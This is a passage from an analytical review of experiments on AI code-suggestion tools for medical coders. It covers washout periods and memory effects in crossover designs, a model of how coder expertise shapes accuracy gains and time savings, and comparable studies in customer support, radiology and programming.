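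Some of this apparent memory is guesswork. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists interpret ten chest X-rays without telling them that a memory test would follow. A median of 35 hours later, the 33 radiologists in the main analysis saw 12 more, half of which were follow-up images of the same patients. They said they remembered 50.0% of the returning patients but also 20.2% of the new ones. Only 5 of the 396 answers included a correct detail, either the patient's pseudonym or the position of the case in the first session. A vague feeling of having seen a patient before would be little help to a coder, who has to remember a code or the finding behind it.

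Recognition seems to disappear within about seven weeks, at least for images that people saw only briefly. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016) showed 11 radiologists 72 bone and joint X-rays for three seconds each and told them to memorise the images. In an immediate test that mixed old and new images, the radiologists were right 72% of the time. After an average of 50 days, they were right 50% of the time, which is chance, and called 47% of both the old and the new images familiar.

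Readers may confidently remember few cases even after a short gap. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, Ryan, Haygood and colleagues (2011) tested 24 radiologists at two centres soon after they first read a set of chest X-rays. Of the 20 repeated images, radiologists at one centre marked an average of only 2.5 as definitely seen before, and those at the other marked 4.9. Most of the memory effect came from their less confident answers.

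### Whether memory changes the answers

A reader can recognise a case without being influenced by it. In Haygood, Ryan and colleagues' *Image recognition and consistency of response*, radiologists judged the position of a catheter on X-rays they had interpreted before. They were no more likely to repeat their first answer on images they recognised than on images they did not, and the trend was slightly in the other direction.

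People may also be influenced by cases they do not recognise. Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, describe an experiment by Maria Kallergi on PET/CT scans of thyroid cancer patients. Kallergi planned a gap between reading the ordinary scans and reading them again with high-resolution scans added, but the two readers did the second reading within two days while she was away. They insisted that they did not remember the cases. Kallergi had them repeat the second reading a month later, and the results differed significantly from both earlier readings, which were similar to each other. The experiment had only two readers, but it is a reason not to rely on coders' assurances that they have forgotten the records.

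A longer gap appears to remove the effect. In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues gave 48 resident pathologists five new biopsy images and five that they had seen 9 to 39 months earlier. Images that were new to some residents were repeats for others, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. The residents' speed, confidence and ratings of difficulty did not differ significantly between new and repeated images, even among those with gaps of 9 to 14 months. This suggests that nine months is enough, but the experiment did not test whether a shorter gap would also work.

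Some cases are also more memorable than others. Haygood, a radiologist, recalls dictating a report on an unremarkable chest X-ray, then dictating another on the same X-ray moments later without noticing. She also recognised a patient's forearm X-ray after four years, because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel for the bone's blood supply. A coder is likely to forget a routine pneumonia within days but remember a gonococcal abscess for months. AI suggestions could also make the most difference on rare, difficult codes, so memory may distort the results most on the records that matter most to the comparison.

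Coders may remember their cases better or worse than these readers did. They spend much longer than three seconds on a hospital record, and Haygood and Evans note that longer viewing makes an image easier to remember. The MKE-Coder records came from 22 departments, and Evans and colleagues found that people remember varied sets of images better than uniform ones. But coders work with text, and people generally remember pictures much better than words.

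Expertise may also affect carryover. In another experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists recognised chest X-rays with 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for people with no medical training, although the two groups were about equally good at recognising everyday scenes. If experienced coders likewise remember records better than novices do, carryover will distort the comparison by a different amount at each level of experience, even if the order is balanced.

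### Recommended and actual gaps

Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, recommend alternating the order of the conditions, shuffling the cases each time and, where possible, leaving a gap between readings. They consider seven weeks adequate, but expect conscious memory to play a minor role even without a gap if the other precautions are taken. Evans and colleagues similarly conclude that a gap need not exceed a month and a half. Charles Metz, a specialist in the evaluation of diagnostic imaging, had earlier advised separating readings by as much time as possible.

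Pathologists who compare glass slides with digital images have no standard washout period either. According to *Validation of digital microscopy*, their washouts range from a few days to many months, and researchers have to weigh the risk of recall against the length of the study. *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, one such comparison, required at least two weeks between sessions, though the gap averaged about six weeks, and randomised the order of sessions for each of its eight readers.

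Three weeks is a fairly ordinary washout period. Haygood, Smith and Sun reviewed 110 radiology experiments and found 68 in which memory could have affected the results. Of the 52 that reported the length of the washout period, including those that had none, 30 left less than three weeks and only 7 left seven weeks or more. The median was 14 days.

The order of the conditions is a more serious gap in the MKE-Coder paper than the length of the washout. Of the 68 radiology experiments, 15 showed at least one condition in the same order to everyone, and another 12 did not give enough detail to tell. In *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, nine of the 18 readers worked without the new images first, and the other nine worked with them first. The team left more than 30 days between sessions, shuffled the order of patients for each reader,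 and let everyone practise with the viewing software on ten other patients beforehand. A coder experiment could copy all of this with little extra effort.

### Designs that avoid repeated records

Researchers who do not trust a washout period can arrange the work so that no coder sees the same record twice, but each way of doing this fails to control for something that the crossover design does.

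| Design | What it controls | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same coders and same records, in balanced order | Coder ability, record difficulty, practice | Memory for records, unequal carryover |
| Same coders, different records per condition | Coder ability, memory for records | Difficulty of the two sets, practice if the order is fixed, knowledge carried over from the tool |
| Different coders per condition, same records | Record difficulty, memory, practice, carryover | Differences in ability, unless there are many coders |
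| Weekly rotation on live work | Memory for records, artificial test conditions | Changes in case mix and workload, knowledge carried over between weeks, lack of reference codes |

The Taiwanese study, in which everyone coded unaided first, would be much fairer if the researchers split the records into two sets, A and B. Half of the coders do set A by hand and set B with AI, and the other half do the reverse. Every record is then coded in both conditions, every coder works in both, and no coder sees the same record twice. Varying which condition comes first as well makes four groups. This requires at least four coders at each level of experience, fewer than the six that three conditions need, and the coders do not have to wait seven weeks between conditions. However, each coder's own gain still depends partly on which records they had in each condition, so the experiment needs more records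 for the same precision.

Using different coders for each condition, as the CliniCoCo pilot did, appeals mainly to large hospitals, or to groups of hospitals that can recruit dozens of coders.

In a weekly rotation, coders alternate weeks of unaided and assisted work on the hospital's incoming records. Each record is coded once, as part of the normal job, so a study can include thousands of records without extra work. However, a week with many complex admissions or a colleague on leave would slow everyone down, and it takes several rotations to average this out. Accuracy is also harder to measure, because someone has to recode a sample of the records to provide reference codes.

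### What a washout cannot fix

A washout period gives coders time to forget the records, but it doesn't remove the effects of a fixed order. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, four neuroradiologists read head scans in a brightly lit room and, more than six months later, read them again in a dim one. The gap was long enough for them to forget most of the scans, but because they all used the bright room first, any general improvement or change in reading habits over those months would look like an effect of the lighting.

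Knowledge that a coder gains from the tool may never wash out. If a novice learns from MKE-Coder that a gonococcal abscess belongs among the infectious diseases, the novice will probably remember this in the next round and apply it to other patients. Li and colleagues give vaccines as an example of a treatment that changes people permanently and therefore does not suit a crossover trial. A recommender that trains its users presents a milder form of this problem. The learning benefits the hospital, but in the experiment it raises scores in a later unaided round and makes the tool look less useful. This distortion is probably largest for novices, who have the most to learn.

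Coders also gain experience from their ordinary work during the gap. MKE-Coder's two gaps total six weeks, in which a Chinese coder with a typical workload handles about 400 cases. This adds nearly a quarter to the experience of someone six months into the job, but little to that of someone with four years. Lengthening each gap to seven weeks would reduce the memory problem but more than double the experience gained between sessions.

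Chomutare and colleagues recommend washouts for future trials because learning or fatigue may have affected the second half of their Easy-ICD trial, which coders did in the same sitting as the first. Rest would help with fatigue. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six radiology studies for changes within a session. According to Haygood and Evans's summary, readers became faster as they went on, and in sessions of 60 or 100 cases they either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end. But a break between the halves would not have undone what coders learned in the first half about the software or the digestive codes. Dealing with that learning requires balanced orders and a practice session beforehand.

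Long gaps also make coders more likely to drop out, and Li and colleagues point out that missing data do more harm in a crossover trial, because a person who misses one period provides no comparison. In an experiment with two coders at each level, if one novice resigned during the washout, a single person would represent all novices.

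## Why the benefit depends on expertise

Even a perfectly balanced experiment would measure how much novices and experts gained without explaining why their gains differ. Suggestions raise a coder's accuracy when they correct codes the coder would have got wrong, and lower it when they lead the coder to abandon codes that would have been right. Expertise changes both effects, and a short formula gives the size of the change.

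### A model of assisted accuracy

The formula uses four quantities:

- p is the coder's unaided accuracy.
- a is the chance that the recommender's suggestion is right.
- s is the chance that a coder who would have chosen a wrong code takes a right suggestion.
- o is the chance that a coder who would have chosen the right code switches to a wrong suggestion. This is the rate of over-reliance.

The gain in accuracy is:

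gain = a × (1 − p) × s − (1 − a) × p × o

The part before the minus sign is the share of codes the suggestions correct, and the part after it is the share they make wrong. MKE-Coder was about 74% accurate without a human coder, so 0.74 is a reasonable value for a. The other values below are guesses, because the coder experiments report only net gains.

Suppose a novice gets 60% of codes right alone, accepts a right suggestion half the time and accepts a wrong one a fifth of the time. Out of 10,000 codes, the novice would get 4,000 wrong alone. The recommender suggests the right code for 2,960 of these, and the novice accepts 1,480 of them. Of the 6,000 codes the novice would get right alone, the recommender suggests a wrong code for 1,560, and the novice accepts 312 of them. The net gain is 1,168 correct codes, or about 12 percentage points.

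| Coder | p | s | o | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net gain | Right with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,480 | 312 | 1,168 | 7,168 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 592 | 117 | 475 | 9,475 |
| Novice who judges suggestions badly | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 888 | 780 | 108 | 6,108 |

(The last four columns are numbers of codes out of 10,000. The recommender alone would get 7,400 right.)

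The novice ends up slightly below the recommender alone, as the interns in the CliniCoCo pilot did. The expert gains about 5 points, less than half the novice's gain, but finishes far above the recommender. The novice who judges badly gains about 1 point from the same tool.

A coder who accepts every suggestion ends up as accurate as the recommender. The novice in the top row would therefore do better to accept everything, gaining 14 points, while an expert who did so would lose 16. The novice who judges badly does worse than one who accepts a random 40% of suggestions, which would gain 5.6 points. That can only happen if wrong suggestions look more convincing than right ones. They could when the tool offers a common code in place of a rare one, such as the plain abscess code N75.1 for a patient with gonorrhoea.

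The same gain can have different causes. If novices get 60% right alone, an s of 0.5 and an o of 0.39 produce a gain of 8.7 points, about what novices gained with MKE-Coder, but so do an s of 0.4 and an o of 0.2. In the first case o is high, and the hospital should teach novices to resist wrong suggestions. In the second s is low, and it should encourage them to accept more of the right ones. To tell which case applies, researchers would have to publish how often coders switched from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

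By the same formula, each extra 10 points of accuracy in the tool adds 3.2 points for the novice in the top row and 1.25 for the expert. MKE-Coder's lead over MSMN would therefore add only 1.9 points for that novice, but real novices gained 6.66 from the switch. The evidence probably helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones, unless they accepted nearly everything.

### When the same codes are hard for both

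The formula holds only if the recommender's mistakes are independent of the coder's, meaning that the recommender is right 74% of the time whether or not the coder would get the code right alone. In practice, a vague note or a rare disease is likely to be difficult for both.

Suppose that half of the codes are easy and half are hard. The recommender gets 90% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones right, which still averages 74%. The novice gets 80% and 40% right, and the expert 98% and 82%. The novice's gain falls from 1,168 codes to 1,072, and the expert's from 475 to 379. Each loses 96 codes, which is about a twelfth of the novice's gain and a fifth of the expert's. The relative gap between their gains is therefore wider when the same codes are hard for both the recommender and the coders.

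In general, shared difficulty lowers the gain by d × (s − o), where d is the amount by which the share of codes that the coder and the tool both get right exceeds p × a. For the novice, that share would be 44.4% under independence and is 47.6% with the easy and hard halves, so d is 0.032. A coder whose o is larger than s benefits from shared difficulty, because more of the tool's wrong suggestions fall on codes that the coder would have got wrong anyway.

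Coders and recommenders sometimes make errors on different codes. The tool in the CliniCoCo pilot helped coders most with deleted diagnoses, probably because a program that scans the whole text finds conditions that a person working from the doctor's list overlooks. For codes like these, d is negative, and the suggestions help more than the simple formula predicts. The opposite is probably true of rare codes, because recommenders and many coders have seen few examples of them.

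### Room for improvement

The simplest reason for unequal gains is that experts have fewer errors to correct. With a recommender that is right 74% of the time, a coder who judged every suggestion correctly could correct 740 codes in 10,000 if they started at 90% accuracy, but 2,960 if they started at 60%.

A coder's room for improvement depends on how well they already code the records in question, not on their years in the job. The senior coders in the CliniCoCo pilot, who were coding another province's records, had plenty of errors to correct, and so did the experienced coders in the Easy-ICD trial. A hospital that gives AI suggestions to experienced coders on a familiar ward should expect less improvement than either study found.

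The benefit depends on both how much room coders have to improve and how well they judge suggestions. If the expert in the table judged suggestions only as well as the novice (s = 0.5, o = 0.2), the expert would lose about 1 point instead of gaining.

### Recognising a code and recalling it

An unaided coder has to think of the right term before looking it up. With a suggestion on the screen, the coder only has to recognise that the code fits, which is usually easier. A novice who has never coded a gonococcal abscess may not think to look among the infectious diseases, but may well see that A54.1 is right when it appears beside the laboratory result. For an expert who already knows where to look, the suggestion only saves time.

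Recognizing the right code still takes some knowledge. In the first weeks of the job, a coder may not know that the cause of an infection can change its code, and may dismiss A54.1 as irrelevant. Coders may therefore benefit most after they have learned the basic rules but before they have met most of the codes. This is a guess, because the coder experiments do not divide the first year into stages.

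Experts would benefit most from suggestions for codes they rarely use. Recommenders are weakest on these codes, so the good suggestions experts get tend to be for familiar conditions. Newer models that handle rare codes better could change this, and experts might gain more from that improvement than novices, who still make mistakes on common codes.

### Skill in checking evidence

A recommender that shows its evidence shifts part of the work from searching to judging. An expert coding the abscess patient knows that the organism matters and looks for a test result, while a novice may stop at the first sentence that matches. Experience therefore raises s and lowers o.

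In the model, the benefit depends more on the coder's judgement than on anything else about the coder. A novice with the expert's judgement (s of 0.8 and o of 0.05) would gain 23 points instead of 12. Novices would benefit greatly if hospitals could teach them to check evidence before they had spent years learning the codes. However, the two skills probably develop together, because knowing a code largely means knowing what evidence it needs.

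Experience therefore reduces the number of errors left to correct but increases the share that suggestions correct. In the table, the novice removes 29% of their errors and the expert 48%. The seniors in the CliniCoCo pilot also seem to have removed a larger share of their errors than the interns did.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance harms experts more than novices because experts have more right codes to lose, even though novices are more likely to fall for a wrong suggestion. With an s of 0.5, the novice in the model still gains something unless they accept more than 95% of the wrong suggestions on codes they would have got right. The expert loses the whole gain when they accept about 25% of such suggestions.

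In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) review research on why people rely too much on algorithms. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that people often put in less effort as the AI improved. Other researchers have found that people give too much weight to predictions from systems that seem accurate.

If the same happens to coders, a better recommender could help an expert less than a weaker one. Raising a from 0.74 to 0.90 would increase the expert's gain from 4.75 points to 6.75 if o stayed at 0.05. But if the expert became less careful and o rose above 0.27, the gain would fall below 4.75 points. This could happen because a coder who sees a wrong suggestion only once in ten codes gets little practice in catching errors.

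Over-reliance is hard to see in the coder experiments because average accuracy can rise while coders accept many wrong codes. Coders also have trouble noticing it, because nobody tells them at the time that a code was wrong.

### Experts' distrust

Experts may also gain less because they ignore good suggestions. Ni and colleagues cite evidence that people abandon algorithms after small mistakes and that workers override recommendations in favour of their own expertise. Experts are more likely than novices to notice a recommender's mistakes, so they have more reason to stop trusting it.

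If distrust lowers the expert's s from 0.8 to 0.2 and o from 0.05 to 0.01, the gain falls from 4.75 points to about 1.2. Distrust can therefore remove most of the benefit, but unlike over-reliance, it can hardly make a coder less accurate than they were without suggestions.

The studies that Ni and colleagues review suggest that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they understand how it works or can adjust its output. The evidence display in MKE-Coder and the threshold slider in CliniCoCo provide this understanding or control, at least in part.

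### Why time savings follow a different pattern

A suggestion raises accuracy only when the coder would have been wrong. It can save time whenever the coder can confirm it quickly, including when the coder would have found the code anyway. In the model, if mistakes are independent, the recommender and the novice are both right 44% of the time, and the recommender and the expert are both right 67% of the time. The expert therefore has fewer errors to correct but can quickly confirm more of the correct suggestions.

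A second formula describes the saving. Let t be the time a coder needs to find a code alone, c the time to check a suggestion, and v the share of codes for which the check is enough. The coder spends c on every code and t on the rest:

time with suggestions = c + (1 − v) × t

share of time saved = v − c ÷ t

Suppose coders check every suggestion and still have to search for the right code half the time. A novice who needs 4 minutes to find a code and 1 minute to check one saves 25% of the time. An expert who needs 2 minutes to find a code and 15 seconds to check one saves 37.5%. The expert saves a larger share because checking takes them less time relative to searching, even if the suggestions never change any of their codes.

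The MKE-Coder results fit this quite well. Almost half of the tool's sets of evidence fully supported a code, so v was about 0.5. The reported time savings were 34.15% for novices and 37.38% for intermediates. If partial support saved no time, checking took roughly 16% of the normal time for novices and 13% for intermediates. Partial support probably saved some time, so these shares are only rough estimates.

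By the same formula, a tool can slow a coder down. When the coder rejects most suggestions, v is small, and reading them takes time on top of the usual search. Long lists raise c, which may be why the Taiwanese coders became more accurate but no faster, whereas coders using Easy-ICD on long notes became faster but no more accurate.

AI suggestions can make people faster but less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment on a similar task, in which 22 people labelled teaching materials with skills from the American school curriculum. Those with AI suggestions took about half as long as those without, but their recall was 7.7% lower and their accuracy 35% lower. Neither drop was statistically significant in such a small group. People alone did best, people with AI came second, and the AI alone did worst. The accuracy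 formula predicts this order when the AI is much less accurate than the people using it and they accept many of its suggestions.

### Customer support

The coder experiments are too small to separate these causes, but researchers have run much larger studies of similar tools in other jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company. The company gradually gave them a tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested replies during chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, much as coders can.

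On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The researchers ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they received the tool. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Experience separately affected the benefit. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year of experience did not improve. The researchers adjusted the skill results for experience and the experience results for skill, which no coder experiment has been large enough to do.

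This agrees with the common summary about coders and goes further, because resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts for the most skilled agents and for the most experienced. The researchers suggest that the tool may distract top agents or tempt them to take an easy answer. No coder experiment has found a reliable loss among experts, though two of the eight Taiwanese coders did slightly worse with suggestions.

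AI suggestions affected speed differently in customer support than in medical coding. The newest support agents cut their time per chat the most, and the most skilled did not cut theirs at all. In the MKE-Coder experiment, intermediate coders saved a slightly larger share of their time than novices. One likely reason is that a skilled support agent already knows what to write, and reading a suggestion takes about as long as typing a familiar answer. But a coder with four years' experience still has to find the evidence in a record of 80,000 words.

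The company did not assign the tool at random, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who had it with agents who had not yet received it. They also plotted output for agents of low, medium and high skill to check for regression to the mean. Output rose in all three groups after agents got the tool, with no sign of the convergence that luck alone would have produced.

The study also gives some evidence that experienced agents distrusted the suggestions at first. On average, agents followed 38% of them. Those with more than a year's experience initially followed 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Everyone followed more over time, and the gap closed within five months. A single-sitting experiment with coders, such as the Easy-ICD trial, would therefore measure experts at their most sceptical. However, the most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over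 time even though the quality of their work had slipped a little, so the apparent growth in trust may be partly over-reliance.

Agents who initially followed the suggestions most closely increased their output by close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. Agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When software failures stopped the suggestions, agents who had used the tool for some time still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. This improvement grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Coders may learn more slowly because they rarely find out what became of a code, whereas agents can see how a customer reacts to a suggested reply.

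Gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents did not know well but for which the tool had enough training data. This supports the recall explanation. For coders, it suggests that AI would help most with codes that are uncommon but not very rare.

### A randomised test at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues describe a randomised version of this experiment that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024. It covered 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, 2,895 of them had an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, while the rest worked as before.

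Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, so this is another case in which speed improved but correctness did not.

These averages include many agents who hardly used the assistant. Almost 18% of those with access never used it, and on a typical day an agent used it in 29% of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant had about four times the effect of having access to it, cutting the time to identify the problem by 27.6% and raising ratings by 0.184.

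Customer service agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment improved most. In the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. The company assigned the assistant at random, so both groups had about the same share of agents who had been lucky or unlucky beforehand. Regression to the mean therefore cannot explain the difference, and this is stronger evidence than any of the coder experiments provide.

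Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when top agents used the assistant, they stayed away from each chat for longer and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues interpret this as a disruption of a routine that already worked well, so the harm seems to have come from something other than accepting bad advice. An experienced coder who reads records in a fixed order might have the same problem when a list of codes appears before they finish reading. The harm would probably be smaller, though, because coders usually finish one record before starting the next.

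The Alibaba result is about skill and provides little evidence about long experience, since every agent was fairly new. Ni and colleagues note that the company's system assigned customers partly based on agents' past performance, so the top agents may have had different kinds of chats from the rest.

### Radiology

The strongest evidence against the common summary comes from an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays. Of the radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, half with AI predictions and half without, and the other 33 read all 60 of their cases both ways. The AI and the radiologist both gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the probability they took as correct.

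The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Its effect ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4 points, while average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Neither years of experience, chest specialisation nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. When the researchers combined all three to predict who would benefit more and who would benefit less, the two groups improved by almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.09 points.

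Unaided skill did not predict the benefit either when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, poor unaided performance had a strong and statistically significant link to large gains. That link was caused by regression to the mean, which may also have exaggerated the pattern among the Taiwanese coders.

The quality of the AI's prediction mattered much more than the radiologist's background. The radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the prediction was within 20 points of the correct probability, and rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Predictions that bad were rare and may have come with unusually difficult cases, but trained specialists evidently follow some badly wrong advice. Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. If coding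 is similar, suggesting a disease that the patient does not have may be worse than leaving out one that they do have.

Experience might matter more for coders than for radiologists. All 140 radiologists had long medical training, and the researchers divided them into less and more experienced at six years. A first-year intern coder and a senior coder differ far more in basic knowledge. The AI also showed only probabilities, with no evidence to check, so the radiologists had little chance to use their expertise to tell good predictions from bad ones. The result still weakens the case for using years in the job to decide who gets a recommender. Among coders past the beginner stage, differences between individuals may be larger than differences between experience bands.

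### Programming

Experienced workers can also lose time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to be done with or without access to AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and models that were among the best in early 2025.

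Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Medical coders may be just as wrong when a survey asks whether a recommender saves them time.

The time formula helps explain the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, so v was low. Checking was also slow. Three-quarters of them read every line of the AI's code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. A suggested diagnosis code is much quicker to check than a change to a large program, which is one reason not to expect a similar slowdown among expert coders.

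The slowdown was larger on types of task the developers knew well and on tasks where they needed no reference material. This fits the idea that suggestions mainly help people who would otherwise have to look something up. The developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Similarly, senior hospital coders know local conventions that a general recommender lacks.

The trial had no novices, so it cannot show whether they would have gained more. Becker and colleagues also warn that their comparisons between types of task are only suggestive, because each uses a small part of the data.

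The research group METR has since repeated its experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers probably had more practice with AI by then, and the tools had improved, so the slowdown among experts in early 2025 was not permanent.

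METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

The blogger TFD (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, although they had badly misjudged its overall effect in the earlier trial. Expert medical coders may likewise know which records a recommender helps with, which is a reason to let them choose when to consult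 it.

Similar refusals could bias coding research. The veteran who left the Kaohsiung trial did not want the AI, but as recommenders become routine, coders who rely on suggestions may refuse to code by hand for a study. Those who agree would be the ones who need the suggestions least.

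## AI suggestions in daily hospital coding

Only one of the coder experiments, at Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan, took place during ordinary work, on records as they arrived from the wards. Dai and colleagues ran it for 13 weeks, from October to December 2024.

### The Kaohsiung trial

A weekly schedule assigned each of the ten coders in the analysis to work by hand or with one of three AI systems. HAN is an older neural network that highlights the words that led to each suggested code. PubMedGPT-2 is a small language model with extra training on medical abstracts, and BioMistral is a larger one with 7 billion parameters. Coders knew whether they had AI suggestions but not which system produced them.

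The software timed each summary from the moment a coder opened the interface until they clicked "save". It also prompted coders at random moments to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale. After quality checks, the team had 10,688 summaries, or about 80 per coder per week.

Coders were faster with all three systems than by hand (P < 0.001 for each), but the most accurate system did not save the most time.

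| System | F1 without a coder | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.53 | most | second |
| BioMistral | 0.75 to 0.78 | second | highest |
| HAN | 0.22 | least | lowest |

(The F1 scores cover all codes on the trial's own records. BioMistral's depends on the version.)

The HAN result is odd. Only a third of the codes HAN suggested were right, and it found only a sixth of the codes the records needed. If the coders used the version in the table, its suggestions could hardly have saved more than a sixth of their time, because they still had to find the other codes themselves.

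The abstract reports that accuracy held up with AI. However, the accuracy scores in the main text measure how closely the models' own codes matched the codes that the coders finally entered. These scores cannot show whether the coders made more or fewer mistakes when they had AI suggestions.

### Why the time savings are uncertain

Some of the extra savings may come from when the summaries were coded. With one manual week in four, an even rotation would have had coders using AI for about 75% of summaries in any month. The share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. If the number of summaries was the same each month, October accounted for about two-thirds of those coded manually but less than a fifth of those coded with AI. Anything else that made coders faster towards the end of the year would then look like a benefit of AI.

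The low October figure may also mean that coders who had AI that week often worked by hand anyway. If so, they partly chose which records to code with AI, which would weaken the randomised comparison. Dai and colleagues add that uptake is hard to measure in a billing department, because a long stay can generate several monthly claims and so several rounds of coding. They left the week out of their main analysis and describe the time savings as effects under routine conditions, not as a clean causal estimate.

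The trial's effective sample is also smaller than its 10,688 summaries. The schedule assigned each coder to one way of working for a whole week at a time, but the team analysed each summary as an independent observation. Ten coders over 13 weeks make at most 130 coder-weeks, or about 32 for each way of working. That is still far more than any other coder experiment has had, and enough to detect a large effect, but the very small P values overstate the certainty.

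The coders were probably not new to the tool either. According to the 2026 paper, the hospital had used the interface for manual entry since February 2023 and added the AI in October 2024. But *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same hospital, reports that AI suggestions were already in use in February 2023. Some coders may therefore have had well over a year of practice with them.

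The trial ended before the rotation was complete because Taiwan changed to a new version of ICD-10-CM, so the coders had slightly unequal exposure to the systems. A version change is also a problem for the recommender because its models, trained on records from 2019 to 2021, could not suggest codes that those records lacked, such as Z86.16 for a past COVID-19 infection. Coders have to find such codes themselves until someone retrains the models.

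### How the coders reacted

The rise in uptake from 37% to 91% shows that a hospital can get coders to use a recommender within three months. This hospital had support from the department's leaders, help from the IT team and training sessions. The rise is weaker evidence of whether the coders liked the tool, since the schedule set when they had to use it.

Less experienced coders were less satisfied, and Generation Y coders gave lower ratings than both older and younger colleagues. Dai and colleagues had expected the less experienced coders to be the most satisfied, reasoning that younger staff adopt new technology more readily. They suggest that senior coders use the suggestions to check their own judgement, while junior coders are unsure what to make of them.

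That would fit the idea that judging a suggestion takes expertise. But "junior" here means a certified coder with up to nine years in the job, so the finding does not cover interns. The coder who withdrew from the trial was close to retirement and had little time left to benefit from learning a new system.

Coders liked HAN least, even though it was the system that highlighted its key words. An explanation apparently does not make up for poor suggestions.

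### Novices and experts as reviewers

In Kaohsiung, as in most hospitals that use a recommender, the coder makes the final decision. Coders are supposed to catch the AI's errors, but how many they catch varies from coder to coder. We can show this by using the previous section's accuracy model in reverse, with the same novice and expert and a recommender that gets 7,400 of 10,000 codes right.

| Reviewer | AI errors corrected, of 2,600 | Right suggestions replaced by wrong codes, of 7,400 |
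|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1,248 (48%) | 1,480 (20%) |
| Expert | 2,223 (86%) | 148 (2%) |

The novice catches half of the AI's errors, while the expert catches six in seven. The novice also does slightly more harm than good by overruling its suggestions, as the interns did in the CliniCoCo pilot, so a hospital that counts this as human review has no real check on the AI. The coders who gain the most correct codes from AI can therefore be the worst people to supervise it.

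The heart failure example that Dai and colleagues gave in their 2024 study shows what a reviewer has to notice. The list of discharge diagnoses included "heart failure", and the program suggested I50.9, the code for heart failure of unspecified type. That suggestion matches the doctor's words perfectly. But the history on admission mentioned *chronic systolic* heart failure, and the hospital's coder changed the code to I50.20, for systolic heart failure. A novice who checks the suggestion against the diagnosis list will approve it. Only someone who knows that heart failure codes depend on the type will go and look for it. (Even the correction may not be the best one, since ICD-10-CM has a separate code for chronic systolic failure, I50.22.)

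### Who should review which records

Few hospitals have enough senior coders to review every code, but they could send them only the codes on which the novice and the AI disagree. In the model, the novice overrules the AI on at least 2,728 of the 10,000 codes and is wrong on 1,480 of them. If a senior coder recoded those 2,728 with 90% accuracy, the total number of correct codes would rise from 7,168 to about 8,375. The senior coder would recode at least 27% of all codes, or 38% if the novice also rejected the AI's suggestion on all 1,040 codes that both would get wrong alone.

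This would miss the wrong suggestions that the novice accepted, because nothing marks them as doubtful. Finding them also requires checking a random sample of accepted codes. The sample can be small, but it should cover every coder, including the seniors.

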